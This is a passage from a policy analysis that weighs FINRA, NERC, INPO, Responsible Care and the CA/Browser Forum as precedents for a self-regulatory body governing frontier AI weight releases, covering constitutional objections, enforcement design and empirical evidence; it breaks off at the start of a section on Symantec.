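The position is different if the weights are still private and the developer plans to publish them within days. An order that is suspended during an appeal, or that takes effect only after a month's review, would come too late. The threat of expulsion would not stop a developer that had already decided publishing was worth it. The body would need the power to issue orders that bind immediately, which is the kind of power the Fifth Circuit does not want a private organization to exercise alone.

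One solution is for the body's staff to test the model and recommend an emergency order, and for the supervisor to issue it. The government would then make the decision on private advice, much as the FCC does with its contractor's figures. This would work only if the supervisor had an official on call who understood the evidence and could sign an order the same day. Congress could also forbid members to publish any model until the supervisor had accepted the model's test results. A slow supervisor would then delay harmless releases, which would hurt their developers, but a missed deadline would not let a dangerous model through.

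### The claim that FINRA itself is unconstitutional

Even a body that followed all these rules would face another objection. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that there cannot be a FINRA for AI because FINRA is unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group that has made the same argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

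Morgan bases his argument on the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which governs how federal officers are appointed. The president appoints senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal securities law, which Morgan considers executive power, but they were not appointed in any of these ways. He argues that SEC supervision does not fix this, because the people who exercise executive power must themselves be properly appointed.

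Walker has shown some sympathy for this argument. His 2023 opinion described FINRA's hearing officers as near copies of the SEC's administrative judges, who the Supreme Court has held are subject to the clause, according to Carlton Fields' *Against All Odds, Alpine Wins Important Injunction*.

The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim against HISA, though it has been the court most hostile to HISA's enforcement powers. It applied a test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the passenger railway. Under that test, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by special law to pursue government objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. HISA's founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the act passed, and the government does not choose its board. HISA is therefore private, so the Appointments Clause does not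 apply to its directors.

The nondelegation doctrine requires the government to have a lot of control over what a private body does. But if the government also controls who runs the body, courts may decide that the body is part of the government and that its directors need formal appointments. The government can avoid both problems by having power over the body's decisions but no say in choosing its board.

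Thomas's design, which he published a week before Morgan's article, does roughly this. On nondelegation, the supervisor approves and can edit every rule, hears appeals, and can enforce the rules directly against members. It would generally handle large fines and orders suspending a model already in use, while the SRO would handle inspections and lighter penalties. Thomas says that giving the SRO exclusive enforcement powers would raise nondelegation problems. On appointments, the board's industry members and its independent members would have to agree on each new independent director. The supervisor could veto candidates but not choose them, and only the board could remove its members.

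Thomas says the board should be insulated to protect AI policy from swings between parties, and that insulation also helps under the Amtrak test. The weak point is the first set of independent directors, whom he suggests the statute might name. A single round of appointments falls short of permanent authority, but challengers could cite it. Their argument would be weaker if the developers founded the body and chose its board before Congress recognized it, as happened with HISA. Thomas does propose starting with a voluntary body.

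None of this would satisfy Morgan, who objects to unappointed people exercising executive power regardless of how the law classifies their employer. If the Supreme Court agreed with him, an AI self-regulator could still test models and draft rules, but government officials would have to make every binding decision. It would keep its expertise but lose most of the independence that makes an SRO attractive to people who distrust the supervisor.

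### Avoiding the doctrine by contract

Developers could avoid these problems by leaving Congress out and signing a contract that sets a weight-release threshold and a penalty for crossing it. The body enforcing the contract would be using powers that its members had given it. The private nondelegation doctrine applies only to government power, so the body could expel a member immediately.

But expulsion from a voluntary body may do a member little harm. If a developer refused to pay a fine, the body would have to sue for breach of contract, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. Developers that refused to join and antitrust law would also remain problems.

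## NERC: electricity standards that went from voluntary to compulsory

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the rules that keep the high-voltage grid running in the continental United States, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). For almost forty years its rules were voluntary. Voluntary compliance worked while each utility had a monopoly in its own region, but it stopped working when utilities had to compete, and in 2005 Congress made the rules compulsory.

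### Partners on a shared grid

On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, according to *Milestones*, NERC's chronology of its standards. It lasted about thirteen hours. Two years later a bill in Congress would have given the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, more authority over reliability. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, by the law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman, recounts how the utilities opposed the bill. The utilities argued that they knew more than the government and could be their own critics, and they offered to set up their own council. The commission agreed, and the industry founded NERC in June 1968.

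While its standards were voluntary, NERC could not punish anyone. Compliance relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025).

Utilities shared a strong interest in reliability. When a power line fails, its electricity shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and shut down in turn. A careless utility could therefore black out its neighbours and damage their equipment, which gave them good reason to monitor it. Being careful also cost a utility little, because regulators let monopoly utilities recover their reliability investments from customers, plus a profit. Everyone also knew which company to blame for a blackout.

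### What competition changed

In 1978 Congress required utilities to buy power from certain small generators. A 1992 law and the FERC orders that followed made utilities carry their competitors' electricity over their own lines at fair rates. Independent companies could now build power plants and compete for sales.

An independent generator that spends money on reliability raises its own costs, and Macey and colleagues point out that its plant then gets called on less often. Everyone on the grid benefits from the spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten firms could spend $10 million on precautions that would save all ten firms $3 million each. If every firm does so, each one saves $30 million and comes out $20 million ahead. A firm that leaves the precautions to the other nine saves $27 million and spends nothing, so each competitive firm that cannot raise its prices has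 a reason to skip them. A monopoly utility would take the precautions anyway, because its customers would repay the $10 million.

Established utilities also worried that the newcomers would not follow the reliability rules, while the newcomers suspected that the rules were rigged. In 1997, a group of electricity traders complained that one of NERC's requirements let utilities discriminate against them.

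The year before, a local fault in Idaho had grown into a blackout that affected two million people across fourteen states, Canada and Mexico. A task force set up by the Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that voluntary cooperation had worked when utilities could pass the cost on to customers, but was "clearly unsustainable" in the new market. The task force also wanted the enforcer of the rules to be truly independent of commercial interests.

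AI developers have never had what utilities lost in the 1990s, captive customers whose payments would cover what a developer gives up by withholding a model's weights. A developer's restraint also benefits its rivals as much as itself. AI has the same suspicion between established firms and newcomers, since open-weight developers have reason to fear a threshold written by companies that only sell hosted models. A voluntary weight-release agreement would therefore start in roughly the conditions under which the task force thought voluntary electricity standards could not last.

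### From draft bill to law

NERC wanted compulsory rules but did not want the government to take over. In 1991 its president wrote to Congress expressing concern about proposals to make FERC responsible for reliability. A year later its board declared that compliance should be mandatory, although NERC had no authority to enforce anything. In 1997 a NERC-appointed panel recommended a self-regulatory body with federal oversight, and the design that followed borrowed heavily from the SEC's system for supervising stock exchanges and brokers.

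Draft bills were circulating by 1998, but they stalled over how to divide authority between the states and the federal government and how much to leave to regional bodies. NERC, the Department of Energy and the industry merged the drafts into one text, which NERC's board approved on 1 February 1999. Sponsors put it into several bills over the next few years, but none passed.

The fallback was to enforce the standards without a federal law. After the 1996 blackouts, some western utilities had signed agreements to pay fines if they violated certain standards, as AI developers could also do. These agreements bound only the companies that signed them. Ontario made NERC's rules mandatory for its own utilities in May 2002. NERC also replaced its board of industry representatives with an independent one, to be ready if Congress acted. But across most of the United States, a utility that broke a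 NERC rule still risked little beyond the disapproval of neighbouring utilities.

On 14 August 2003 a FirstEnergy transmission line in Ohio shut down after touching a tree that the company had failed to trim. The electricity moved to other lines and overloaded them. An alarm that should have warned the operators did not sound, and FirstEnergy had not trained its staff well enough to recognize the problem without it. A neighbouring company, American Electric Power, also mismanaged the flow on its lines. About 50 million people in eight states and Canada lost power. Nearly 100 people died in New York City alone, and estimates of the economic loss range from $4.5 billion to $10 billion.

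Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to the blackout. They also criticized some standards as unclear, but put more of the blame on NERC's lack of enforcement power and structural independence from the industry. Their most important recommendation was that the US government make the standards mandatory.

Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 8 August 2005, which copied almost word for word the text that NERC had agreed with the industry six years earlier. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organization in July 2006 and approved a first set of 83 standards the following March. They became enforceable on 18 June 2007, twenty-two months after the Act. NERC had a head start because it had turned its old guidelines into 90 measurable standards before the Act passed, whereas an AI body would have to write its first threshold from scratch.

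### How NERC enforces its standards

The 2005 Act covers all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system, whether or not they have joined any organization. The system is roughly the power plants and the high-voltage lines. NERC keeps a register of the firms that must comply and sets minimum sizes for some categories. Generating units generally count above 20 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical capacity, and transmission lines count from 100 kilovolts. NERC will also register a firm of any size if it is material to the grid's reliability.

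A firm can appeal its registration, but only about 35 have done so since 2007. The register usually held 1,200 to 1,400 firms and recently passed 1,800, after FERC pushed NERC to add more owners of wind and solar plants. An AI law could likewise place the duty on anyone who trains a model above a certain threshold, so that a developer could not escape it by staying out of the SRO. The catch-all is also worth copying, because a model just under the threshold might still be dangerous.

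A firm violates a NERC standard if it fails to do what the standard requires, even if nobody loses power. The standards cover tasks such as trimming vegetation, training operators, protecting computers against attack, and balancing supply and demand from moment to moment. A weight-release threshold would also have to apply before any harm occurred.

NERC delegates most of the enforcement to six Regional Entities, private non-profits that each cover part of the continent. They audit and spot-check firms, and take reports from firms that find their own violations. The Act requires any penalty to take account of a firm's efforts to fix the violation promptly, which gives firms a reason to report themselves. A similar provision would be of little use once a developer had published a model's weights, but it might help with earlier lapses, such as a skipped safety test or a badly protected copy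 of the weights.

When a Regional Entity finds a violation, it nearly always settles with the firm. First and Faugust report that 981 of the 1,025 violations NERC published in one simplified format between 2011 and 2020 had settlement agreements attached. FERC adjusts its maximum penalty for inflation every January, and the 2025 maximum was $1,584,648 per violation per day. NERC's guidelines, last updated in 2021, give a lower maximum of $1,291,894.

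At FERC's rate, a single violation that lasted 100 days could in theory cost $158 million. Actual penalties can be tiny. In October 2009 NERC sent FERC a batch of 564 penalties against 140 firms, to clear a backlog of older and relatively minor cases. It set 541 of them at zero. The other 23, against eight firms, ranged from $1,000 to $15,000 and totaled $91,000. FERC has re-examined the full record of a contested case only once, in 2015, when it upheld a penalty of $52,000.

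Daily penalties make sense for a utility, which can end them by fixing the fault, but they would be awkward for published weights. If only the day of release counted, the maximum would be about $1.6 million, which a large developer would barely notice. If every day that copies remained in circulation counted, the maximum would reach $578 million after a year and keep growing, and the developer could do nothing to stop it. A weight-release body would do better to set one large penalty in advance, tied to what the developer stood to gain.

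FERC oversees NERC. It approves NERC's standards, procedural rules and budget, and it can also penalize a utility directly. NERC must notify FERC of each penalty, and the firm then has thirty days to seek a review, or FERC to start one, before the penalty takes effect. The Fifth Circuit wanted something close to this process from the horseracing authority.

NERC does not depend on the goodwill of its largest firms for money either. In 2008 it charged its costs to electricity users in the United States and Canada, and it had 95 employees and a $34 million budget, according to its *Annual Report 2008* (2009).

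NERC also enforces its standards without the threat of expulsion, which FINRA relies on. Expelling a utility would make little sense because its customers would lose electricity. NERC's penalties are still binding because a company cannot run a power plant or a transmission line and opt out of the rules. An AI body with the same legal backing would not have to rely on expulsion either.

### How well the system has worked

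In the first years, NERC and the Regional Entities documented trivial lapses as thoroughly as serious ones, and they received more than 1,200 reports of violations in 2008 alone. By 2010, about 3,000 of the 5,500 possible violations on record were still open. NERC then began sorting cases by risk, so a firm can now fix a minor violation without a penalty, and NERC just records it. Even so, the average open violation in 2013 was about eleven months old. A weight-release body would have few members and few releases to judge, so it could probably avoid a backlog like this.

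NERC's slow rule-making is a more worrying precedent. In 2010 a new standard took an average of 21.7 months to get through its process, while the SEC took four months to review FINRA's founding by-laws. In March 2010, FERC published a batch of orders, which people in the industry called the "March Massacre", criticizing NERC's performance, including its delay over a standard for managing swings in the grid's frequency.

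Macey and colleagues think the problem is who controls NERC. Large utilities can cast votes in up to five of the ten industry groups that approve standards, which in practice lets them block reforms. Macey's team argues that the utilities see wind farms, solar plants and batteries as rivals, and that NERC has therefore been slow to write the rules a grid with many of them would need. FERC is a weaker check than it appears because it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when it reviews a standard.

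Some of this is a disagreement about energy policy. NERC's chief executive told the Senate in 2023 that conventional power plants were closing too fast, and someone who shares his concern will see the conduct the professors call biased as prudent. But the complaint about delay is hard to dismiss as a policy disagreement, because in 2010 FERC, which had no power plants to protect, was also pressing NERC to prepare for more renewable power.

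The worst failure since the standards became compulsory came in February 2021, when a winter storm cut off power to about 10 million people in Texas. At least 246 people died in the storm, most of them because the power was out. NERC had foreseen at least part of the problem after studying how power plants failed in an earlier southern cold snap, but it only made recommendations, which Texas grid operators ignored. By July 2022 NERC had adopted three revised standards on preparing for winter. Some of what went wrong was outside its authority, since the states decide whether natural-gas wells must withstand extreme cold, and neither NERC nor FERC can order anyone to build a power plant.

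First and Faugust give a more favourable account of the system's first twenty years. They wrote in a personal capacity, but both are lawyers at FERC, which supervises the system. They describe NERC moving from rigid paperwork to a sensible focus on serious risks, while FERC kept it from becoming too lenient. In 2017 FERC refused to let NERC stop publishing minor violations that firms had logged themselves. In 2022 it rejected a plan to drop the minimum frequency of audits for the companies that run the grid. They also credit NERC with trying to set standards faster. Since 2023 its board has been able to order a new standard in extraordinary circumstances if the industry's own process fails to produce one.

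The evidence is mostly about procedure, and it shows that a determined supervisor can keep an SRO's enforcement open to inspection for two decades. It provides much less information about whether enforcement has prevented blackouts. In 2014 FERC remarked that it was difficult to gauge how much NERC's simplified process benefited reliability, and in 2024 it was still ordering NERC to develop a full set of performance measures.

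Some indirect evidence suggests that the standards help. Macey and colleagues accept that NERC has been reasonably successful in many respects. They also note that severe weather, rather than the operating mistakes that NERC's standards are meant to prevent, caused at least eight of the ten worst disruptions between 2009 and 2014. Perhaps compulsory standards made those mistakes rarer, though better equipment could have done the same. Either way, an industry can obey its rules and still suffer disasters that the rules do not cover. A weight-release threshold would carry the same risk if it covered help with biological weapons, say, but not a new kind of cyberattack.

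NERC's plan for a grace period would be dangerous to copy. First and Faugust report that in late 2024 NERC planned to let firms learn to comply with some new standards without fear of a penalty. NERC hoped this would make them less inclined to hold up new rules. That trade is sensible for utilities, but a grace period for a weight-release threshold would encourage developers to publish weights before it ended.

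### Why utilities were easier to bind

A company that sells electricity in Ohio needs wires in Ohio, so it cannot move abroad, and regulators can always find its wires. Outside the United States, the grid extends only into much of Canada and the northern part of Baja California, so NERC could cover it through arrangements with a handful of governments. But a developer can publish a model's weights abroad, and people in Ohio can download them the same day. To match NERC's reach, an AI body would need the cooperation of every country where someone could build a model above the threshold, including China, which has far less reason to accept an American regulator than Ontario had.

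A fault on the grid also hurts the company that causes it. The trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim took down its own lines first. Misuse of model weights, by contrast, mostly harms people outside the company that released them, perhaps much later and in a way that nobody can trace to a particular model.

Suppose that releasing also directly damaged a developer's own business, as a grid failure damages a utility's. If this lowered the developer's score for releasing in the earlier table of invented scores by 5, releasing would score 3 against 6 for holding back when its rival held back, and −1 against 0 when its rival released. The developer would hold back in both cases without any enforcer. Utilities had some of this built-in penalty throughout the 1990s, and they still needed a law. Developers have much less of it, so a weight-release body would have to supply nearly all of the deterrence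 itself.

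## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: two bodies without legal power

American nuclear utilities began inspecting one another soon after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, and still do, although no law requires it. They work through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which cannot fine a member or close a plant. Ten years later the chemical industry started Responsible Care, a programme with just as little legal power. INPO's admirers credit it with making reactors much safer. Economists who studied Responsible Care found no sign that the programme reduced its members' pollution, and some evidence that it made their pollution worse.

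### How INPO puts pressure on a utility

When utilities founded INPO in December 1979, they already answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. They wanted to hold one another to a higher standard than the NRC's rules, because a second accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country.

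INPO's teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant periodically and watch people work. They present their findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating (in the 1980s, the lowest was a 5). INPO keeps the ratings from the public but has traditionally shown them to the chief executives at their annual conference, where the head of a badly rated utility sits among colleagues who can see how it compares. The conference still takes place, and in November 2025 the NRC's chairman, David Wright, spoke on stage there with INPO's Jeff Place, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

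INPO also accredits training programmes and analyses mishaps so that other plants can learn from them. Its board consists of utility executives, so its inspectors work for the people they inspect. Critics see the same conflict of interest in FINRA. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an INPO council of 9 to 15 people, mostly outsiders, but it can only advise.

A bad inspection can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). By 1984 NEIL required INPO's reports as a condition of cover, so a utility could not hide a poor rating from the company that set its premiums. Because the utilities own NEIL jointly, careful ones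 help pay when a careless one has an accident.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s. On 11 January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a chronology of INPO's attempts to improve the plant. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC with a statement accepting management's responsibility (Austin 1988).

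In December 1984 INPO's inspectors saw performance declining and warned the two top executives. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, reports that the inspectors had listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. The company's managers responded defensively at the exit meeting, so Pate wrote again. In April 1986 he sent a small team to check on progress and met Everett privately about a recent error with the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power.

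The NRC had similar worries. In June 1986 it criticized the plant's management and imposed a $200,000 penalty for repeated errors by operators, whom it described as generally complacent. INPO inspected the plant again that October, found some improvement and raised the rating to a 4. The NRC's chairman met Everett privately in November.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. INPO had complained about poor supervision for more than two years, but it learned how bad things were only after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, then told the NRC when nothing changed. Witnesses later described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. The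 NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

The company's executives kept resisting after the shutdown. INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers at Everett's request, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting them. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's approach to running reactors had not fundamentally changed. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the executives in September, and a spokesman called it "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO rated the plant 5 again that month. In December the company refused to let INPO see its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate argued with the chief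 operating officer by telephone.

In his January letter, Pate bypassed the executives and told the board that the low standards came from headquarters, where nobody appeared to have lost a job, and that operators felt the company had made them scapegoats. He wanted every director to have a copy, and he asked Everett to send the letter to NEIL, the utilities that co-owned the plant and the leaders of the NRC. By September 1988 the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) was writing to him about the plant.

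INPO's record here is mixed. Its inspectors spotted the decline 27 months before the NRC closed the plant, and they correctly blamed management. But private letters and bad ratings did not change management's behavior. Pate's final letter had more force because it was meant for people who could dismiss the executives, raise the company's insurance premiums or keep the reactors shut. It is hard to judge how much the letter contributed to the change in leadership, since the plant had already been idle for nine months and nothing in the letter shows that NEIL had raised the company's premium.

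King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), write that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC closed one of the plants after its own inspection. The Peach Bottom shutdown came before Pate's letter, so the letter cannot have caused it.

### Responsible Care: codes without checks

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox cite industry figures showing that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Trade associations do not normally regulate their members' environmental practices. Nash observes that they have done so only in industries that citizens and governments distrust.

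The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, emergency planning and how customers handled products.

The codes listed what companies had to manage but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

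Each company graded its own progress and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the assessment. The association said it would revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for this. One of its own board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could go in punishing one another.

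### Did the members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of each size and industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores.

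They then asked whether members' scores improved faster than other companies' after 1990. In the table, a minus sign means members improved more slowly. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely similar plants' emissions normally vary.

| Comparison | Companies | Individual plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members with non-members | −0.045 a year | −0.021 a year |
| The same company or plant, in and out of the programme | −0.070 a year (not statistically significant) | −0.009 a year (not statistically significant) |

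The top row could mislead if members differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. The bottom row avoids much of that problem, but its estimates are imprecise because they depend on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme slowed its members down, but they are more confident that it did not speed them up.

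The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members, according to King and Lenox's company-level estimates. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox also found that companies which polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members. Economists call this adverse selection, where bad performers have the most to gain from an association's good name if it cannot keep them out. But many of the heavy polluters had presumably joined for other reasons, because the association dated back to 1872 and existing members had to accept the codes to stay. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that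 stayed out, but the result was barely significant, and the companies that left were dirtier too. King and Lenox saw no rush of polluters into the programme. Their data are better evidence that it sheltered poor performers than that it attracted them, though either would be bad for an association whose members join to be trusted.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with the selection problem more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They needed a factor that would push a company into Responsible Care without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied, so they used the company's other plants. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey put pressure on a Dow plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but that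 pressure does not directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana. That is plausible, although the study includes statistical tests for this kind of problem. The size of the effect also varies. The study's earlier version, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7–9% in pollution per employee in several specifications and no significant average effect in others. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

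The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which pairs members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents.

One likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside it. Companies already wanted fewer explosions, so they had reason to take other members' advice. A weight-release agreement is more like the pollution code, because outsiders would bear most of the harm.

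### Outside certification

The association started a voluntary peer review in 1996. In 2002 it announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). The requirement took effect in 2005, with the first audits due by the end of 2007 and renewals every three years.

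The industry apparently responded to its critics. When reporters asked about King and Lenox's findings, an industry representative said a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the study with directly helping to improve the programme.

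Certification made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with those of other companies, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

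The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, so a company with high emissions could pass if its paperwork was in order. Companies may also have had less left to improve by then. Government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, so an audit would often have confirmed only that a company was doing what the law already required.

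An AI body could easily repeat the mistake of auditing only procedures. An auditor might certify that a developer has a policy for testing dangerous capabilities, a committee to review the results and a manager responsible for both. But the auditor would have to test a model to establish whether it was above the weight-release threshold.

### Why INPO is thought to have done better

Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged the organization highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work for three differences between INPO and the chemical makers' body: INPO had fewer member companies, those companies competed less, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". NEIL's access to inspection reports is a fourth difference.

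The regulator probably mattered most at Peach Bottom. The NRC could already shut a reactor for the conduct INPO was criticizing, so when Pate asked Everett to send his letter to the NRC, he was giving evidence to an agency that could act on it. The chemical makers' association had no comparable agency to write to, because most of what its codes required in 1988 went beyond the law and a government inspector could not have punished a company for ignoring it.

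Shared exposure to a disaster is a weaker explanation, because both industries had it. Bhopal damaged every chemical company's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged every nuclear utility's. But a trade association can repair its industry's reputation without improving its members' conduct. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the Responsible Care programme began. This protection may also have given members less reason to police one another.

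Weak competition may explain more of INPO's success than its admirers would like. Monopoly utilities could pass the cost of safety on to customers, an ability that had helped NERC's voluntary standards work without a strong regulator. Running a reactor carefully also pays, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A chemical company that spent more than its rivals to cut emissions the law already allowed simply had higher costs.

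However, INPO has survived the spread of competition in electricity, though that doesn't prove it still works as well. And Philadelphia Electric's managers resisted INPO for three years, even though the company was a monopoly that could have recovered the cost of improvements. Low competition makes it cheaper to comply, but a company that doesn't think it has a problem may still not do so.

The two programmes may also differ less than they appear to. INPO exists to prevent accidents, and Responsible Care seems to have helped prevent them too. Responsible Care failed on pollution, but INPO has no pollution code to compare with it. The evidence for INPO is also weaker. Economists could compare chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care, but nearly all nuclear utilities joined INPO at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem with studying concentrated industries.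 Reactors may have become safer because the NRC tightened its rules or because operators gained experience, and there is no group of similar utilities outside INPO to compare them with.

### What AI developers have in common with the utilities

There are few enough frontier AI developers, perhaps a dozen, that their chief executives could meet once a year and look at each other's ratings. The meeting would cost little, and confidentiality would suit the subject, since a public report on how a model helps with weapons could itself be dangerous. But important developers would be missing if the Chinese companies stayed away.

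The developers share only some of the exposure. If criminals used a published model to cause a disaster, governments might restrict the whole industry, or they might restrict only open weights. In the second case, a company that sells hosted models could gain customers from its rivals. A nuclear utility could not expect to gain this way from another utility's accident, because every INPO member ran reactors.

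The other conditions are mostly missing. Developers compete hard, have no captive customers, and do not jointly own an insurer like NEIL. If Pate's counterpart at an AI body wrote to the government about a defiant developer, officials might have no power to act, because publishing weights is generally legal.

INPO's method also takes time. Its inspectors visited Peach Bottom in December 1984, came back a year later, and returned twice in 1986. The reactors kept running during this period, and the NRC retained the power to shut them down. If a similar body found a developer careless after the developer had published a model's weights, it could at most improve the next release. Peer inspection would be more useful earlier, when inspectors could still find that a testing team was too small or that managers were ignoring its warnings. Inspectors might well notice such problems before a government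 agency did, as INPO did at Peach Bottom, but stopping a release would still require someone with the power to forbid it.

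## Web certificates: private rules enforced by browser makers

A browser tells a bank's real website from a thief's copy by checking the site's certificate, a small file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, and its browser shows a full-page warning when someone visits a site with a certificate from any other authority.

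An authority can normally issue a certificate for any website, even one that has never been its customer. If it carelessly gives a thief a certificate for a bank's site, the thief can impersonate the bank and read what customers send. Boing Boing (2017) described such mistakes as a potential threat to virtually everyone on the internet. Every authority has to follow the same rules, because a bank that chooses a careful authority is still at risk if the thief can go to a careless one.

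No statute backs those rules, but two big authorities, Symantec and Entrust, sold their certificate businesses after browser makers decided to stop trusting them.

### A rule-making body that cannot punish

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the industry's Baseline Requirements. These cover how an authority must check who controls a site and what a certificate must contain. They also require the authority to revoke (cancel) a faulty certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault.

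Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a member proposing a rule change needs two other members to endorse it. Members discuss the proposal for at least seven days and then have seven days to vote. It passes with two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers. Members then get at least 30 days to declare any patents the new rule would affect. At its fastest, the process takes a little over six weeks, much less than a major rule change took at FINRA or NERC. The double vote may be worth copying too. If open-weight developers and developers of hosted models voted separately, neither group could set the weight-release threshold alone.

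Browser makers still have more power than certificate authorities. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that Clint Wilson of Apple proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days. HARICA, a Greek academic authority, argued that 100 days would be short enough. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* reports that 25 authorities, including HARICA, voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. All four browser makers that voted were in favour. Any of them could have set the limit for its own browser anyway, which may explain why no authority voted against the proposal.

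The Forum cannot punish a member that breaks the rules. Under its bylaws, it has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Entrust still had a vote after browsers had started rejecting its new certificates, and was one of the five abstainers on the 47-day limit.

Browser makers require certificate authorities to follow the Forum's rules, can add their own conditions, and punish violations. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains that an authority stays on Chrome's list only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk it poses. The browser makers' power also crosses borders. The Chinese certificate authorities iTrusChina and SHECA were among those that voted for the 47-day limit. A Chinese authority needs Chrome to accept its certificates, whereas FINRA and NERC have no comparable hold over a Chinese company that stays out of their markets.

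### Symantec

Symantec bought its certificate business from VeriSign for $1.28 billion in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. In January 2015, the business accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates.

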